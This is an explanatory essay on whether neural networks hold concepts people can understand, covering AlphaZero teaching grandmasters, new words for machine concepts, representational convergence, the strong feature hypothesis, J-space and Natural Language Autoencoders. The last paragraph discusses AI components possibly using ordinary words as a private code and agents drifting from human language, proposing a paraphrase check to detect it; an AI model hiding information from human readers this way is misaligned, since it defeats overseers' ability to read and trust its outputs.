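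One concept combined restricting the opponent's pieces with exploiting small weaknesses. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that slightly exposed the black king, which made a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster chose a more natural bishop move but understood AlphaZero's idea after seeing its line. They solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. Another concept, about valuing space and activity above material, did not transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of its puzzles before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

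The results suggest that AlphaZero has some unnamed concepts that experts can learn. These concepts seem close to what experts already know, since the grandmasters could explain the moves in ordinary chess language. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position, because it never learned rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early.

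The experiment cannot show how common untranslatable concepts are. The 97.6% of candidates that failed the teachability filter may include familiar concepts and vectors that applied to only one position. The student in that filter was also a network, so passing it did not guarantee that a person could learn the concept.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but people usually discuss ideas in words as well. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for machine concepts. It describes AlphaZero's concepts as "alien, but learnable", using "alien" more loosely than Ayonrinde and Jaburi do.

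A new word can also remind researchers that they do not yet know what they have found. OpenAI researchers reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, because it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that are easy to miss when both have the same name.

They also taught a language model new words by adding each one to its vocabulary and training only that word's vector on examples of preferred responses. People could then use the words in ordinary prompts. Two of the words taught the model human concepts, one for controlling the length of responses and one for making them more varied. A third word, good_M, instead stood for the model's own idea of a good response, and people could use it to see what kind of text that idea produced.

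Hewitt and colleagues argue that a short word is more useful than a long description in existing words because short words are easier to combine. Someone who had to describe a house from scratch each time would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. The argument works best for concepts with long definitions, because a single word lets people reason with the concept as a unit, as "inflation" does in economics.

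A new word for an untranslatable concept would only name it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it, and they expect new words to succeed when a concept is just beyond what people already know. A new word that works is also limited evidence about the model's concepts. Very different vectors made Qwen write code, so a learned word vector might be only one of many with the same effect, and it need not match a concept the model already had.

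### When models agree with each other

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect networks and people to share concepts. The world has regularities that appear in training data, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns them. People learn about the same world, so they may form many of the same concepts.

Several results are consistent with this view. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, from Huh and others, proposes that increasingly capable models develop a shared statistical representation of reality, even when their training objectives or kinds of data differ. Gröger and others later adjusted the similarity measures for model size. Pierucci and colleagues report that the evidence for overall convergence then became much weaker, but the models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. For example, two models might both place dogs near wolves and violins near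 cellos, but disagree about whether animals are closer to musical instruments or to vehicles. SAEs trained on different collections of text also share some latents.

Sparsity could also lead people and networks to similar concepts. If both need to describe the world using a few concepts at a time, both may do better with "tree" and "sidewalk" than with "sidewalktree".

But this argument assumes that people and networks have similar limits. An SAE merges features when too few latents can be active at once. A person can think about only a handful of ideas at a time, so people might likewise have one merged concept where a network has room for several. A language model also trains on far more text than anyone could read, so it may have uses for distinctions that nobody needs in everyday life.

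Models can converge on features that do not match human concepts, and non-robust features are an example. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others that were trained separately. Ilyas and others proposed that this happens because the classifiers learn the same slight patterns from similar data. If so, the models rely on the same patterns, which people barely notice.

Features that several models share could still be more likely to match human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that features shared across networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. Even if this is true, people might not be able to describe those features, because the brain responds to many things that people cannot describe. A more direct test would check whether people can predict the activations of latents shared by several models better than those of equally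 active latents found in only one. If they could not, convergence between models would be a poor reason to expect their features to match human concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as models become more capable. Models that were worse than people could improve by becoming more like us, but a superhuman model has to do something we cannot. Schut and colleagues point out that superhuman performance can come from raw computing power or from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, so it doesn't always require new concepts.

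### Computation that may not consist of features

The *strong feature hypothesis* assumes that a network's whole computation consists of features, each with its own direction and each understandable on its own. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. The evidence for the weak version of the linear view does not establish this stronger claim.

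A computer program that repeats an instruction ten times needs a counter, a simple variable that may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a similar variable, the passages that activated it might seem unrelated, and its latent would look like a xeno-representation. Yet anyone who knew the procedure would understand it immediately. So an unlabelled latent may represent a familiar idea that makes sense only in the context of the surrounding computation.

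Some knowledge may not correspond to any variable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called knowledge tacit when a system acts on it without representing it. For example, a chess program might move its knights legally because many small mechanisms work together, although no part of it represents the rule. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce, without representing that goal.

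AlphaZero may sometimes choose a move simply because a long search favoured it. The program must represent the choice somewhere, but it may have no variable that represents the reason for it. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains each choice and that the network represents that concept along a direction, so their method would miss these cases.

Even a genuine feature leaves much of the computation unexplained. A feature labeled "Arabic" might depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar, and the label would be the same in both cases. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about complete maps of a network. Biologists have mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone has not explained how its nervous system works.

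A defender of the strong feature hypothesis could call any variable that a network uses a feature, including the counter. That answers the first objection, but the defender must then give up the idea that people can understand each feature from the passages that activate it. Tacit knowledge is a harder problem. The defender could reply that a language model's fixed number of layers limits how long a hidden calculation can be before the model produces a token. However, the model can continue a calculation across many tokens, and even a short calculation can depend on tacit knowledge.

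A more modest reply is that features explain part of the computation well, as with the spelling of "short". Nobody knows how much of the rest could be explained the same way. An SAE's error doesn't tell us, because the SAE may have missed some features or some of the computation may not consist of features. The modest claim is enough for safety researchers who want to find one dangerous representation, but certifying a model by checking every feature requires the strong claim.

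### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and others published a study of the parts of a model's internal activity that can affect what it later says. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the study's method, the Jacobian lens, finds patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the text. Gurnee and others call these verbalizable representations *J-space* and compare them to a global workspace, an idea from psychology about information that is widely available in the mind, including for speech.

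The study makes the selection problem easier to investigate because it starts from words that the model's activity makes more likely, rather than from a researcher's list of concepts. Researchers can then ask how much of the model's activity lies outside J-space and whether that activity affects behaviour.

Whether a feature lies in J-space does not determine whether people can understand it. A counter or a grammatical feature might lie outside J-space because it has no direct effect on later words, yet a researcher could explain it easily. A pattern inside J-space might make both "betrayal" and "cadence" more likely because it represents a distinction that neither word captures.

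Natural Language Autoencoders, which Pierucci and colleagues also discuss, offer a more direct measure. They turn an activation vector into a written description, then try to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The error shows how much information the description lost. If a concept can be put into words but takes many of them, longer descriptions should reduce the error. If the error stayed large however long the description became, that would be a better sign that the vector holds something that can't be put into words, provided that the vector was not mostly noise.

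A small error would not prove that people understand the vector, because the two parts of the system might use ordinary words as a private code. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which AI agents began with human language but drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at a task. Researchers could check for such a code by having people rewrite each description in their own words before the system rebuilds the vector. If the error then rose sharply, the original text must have carried information that its human readers missed.
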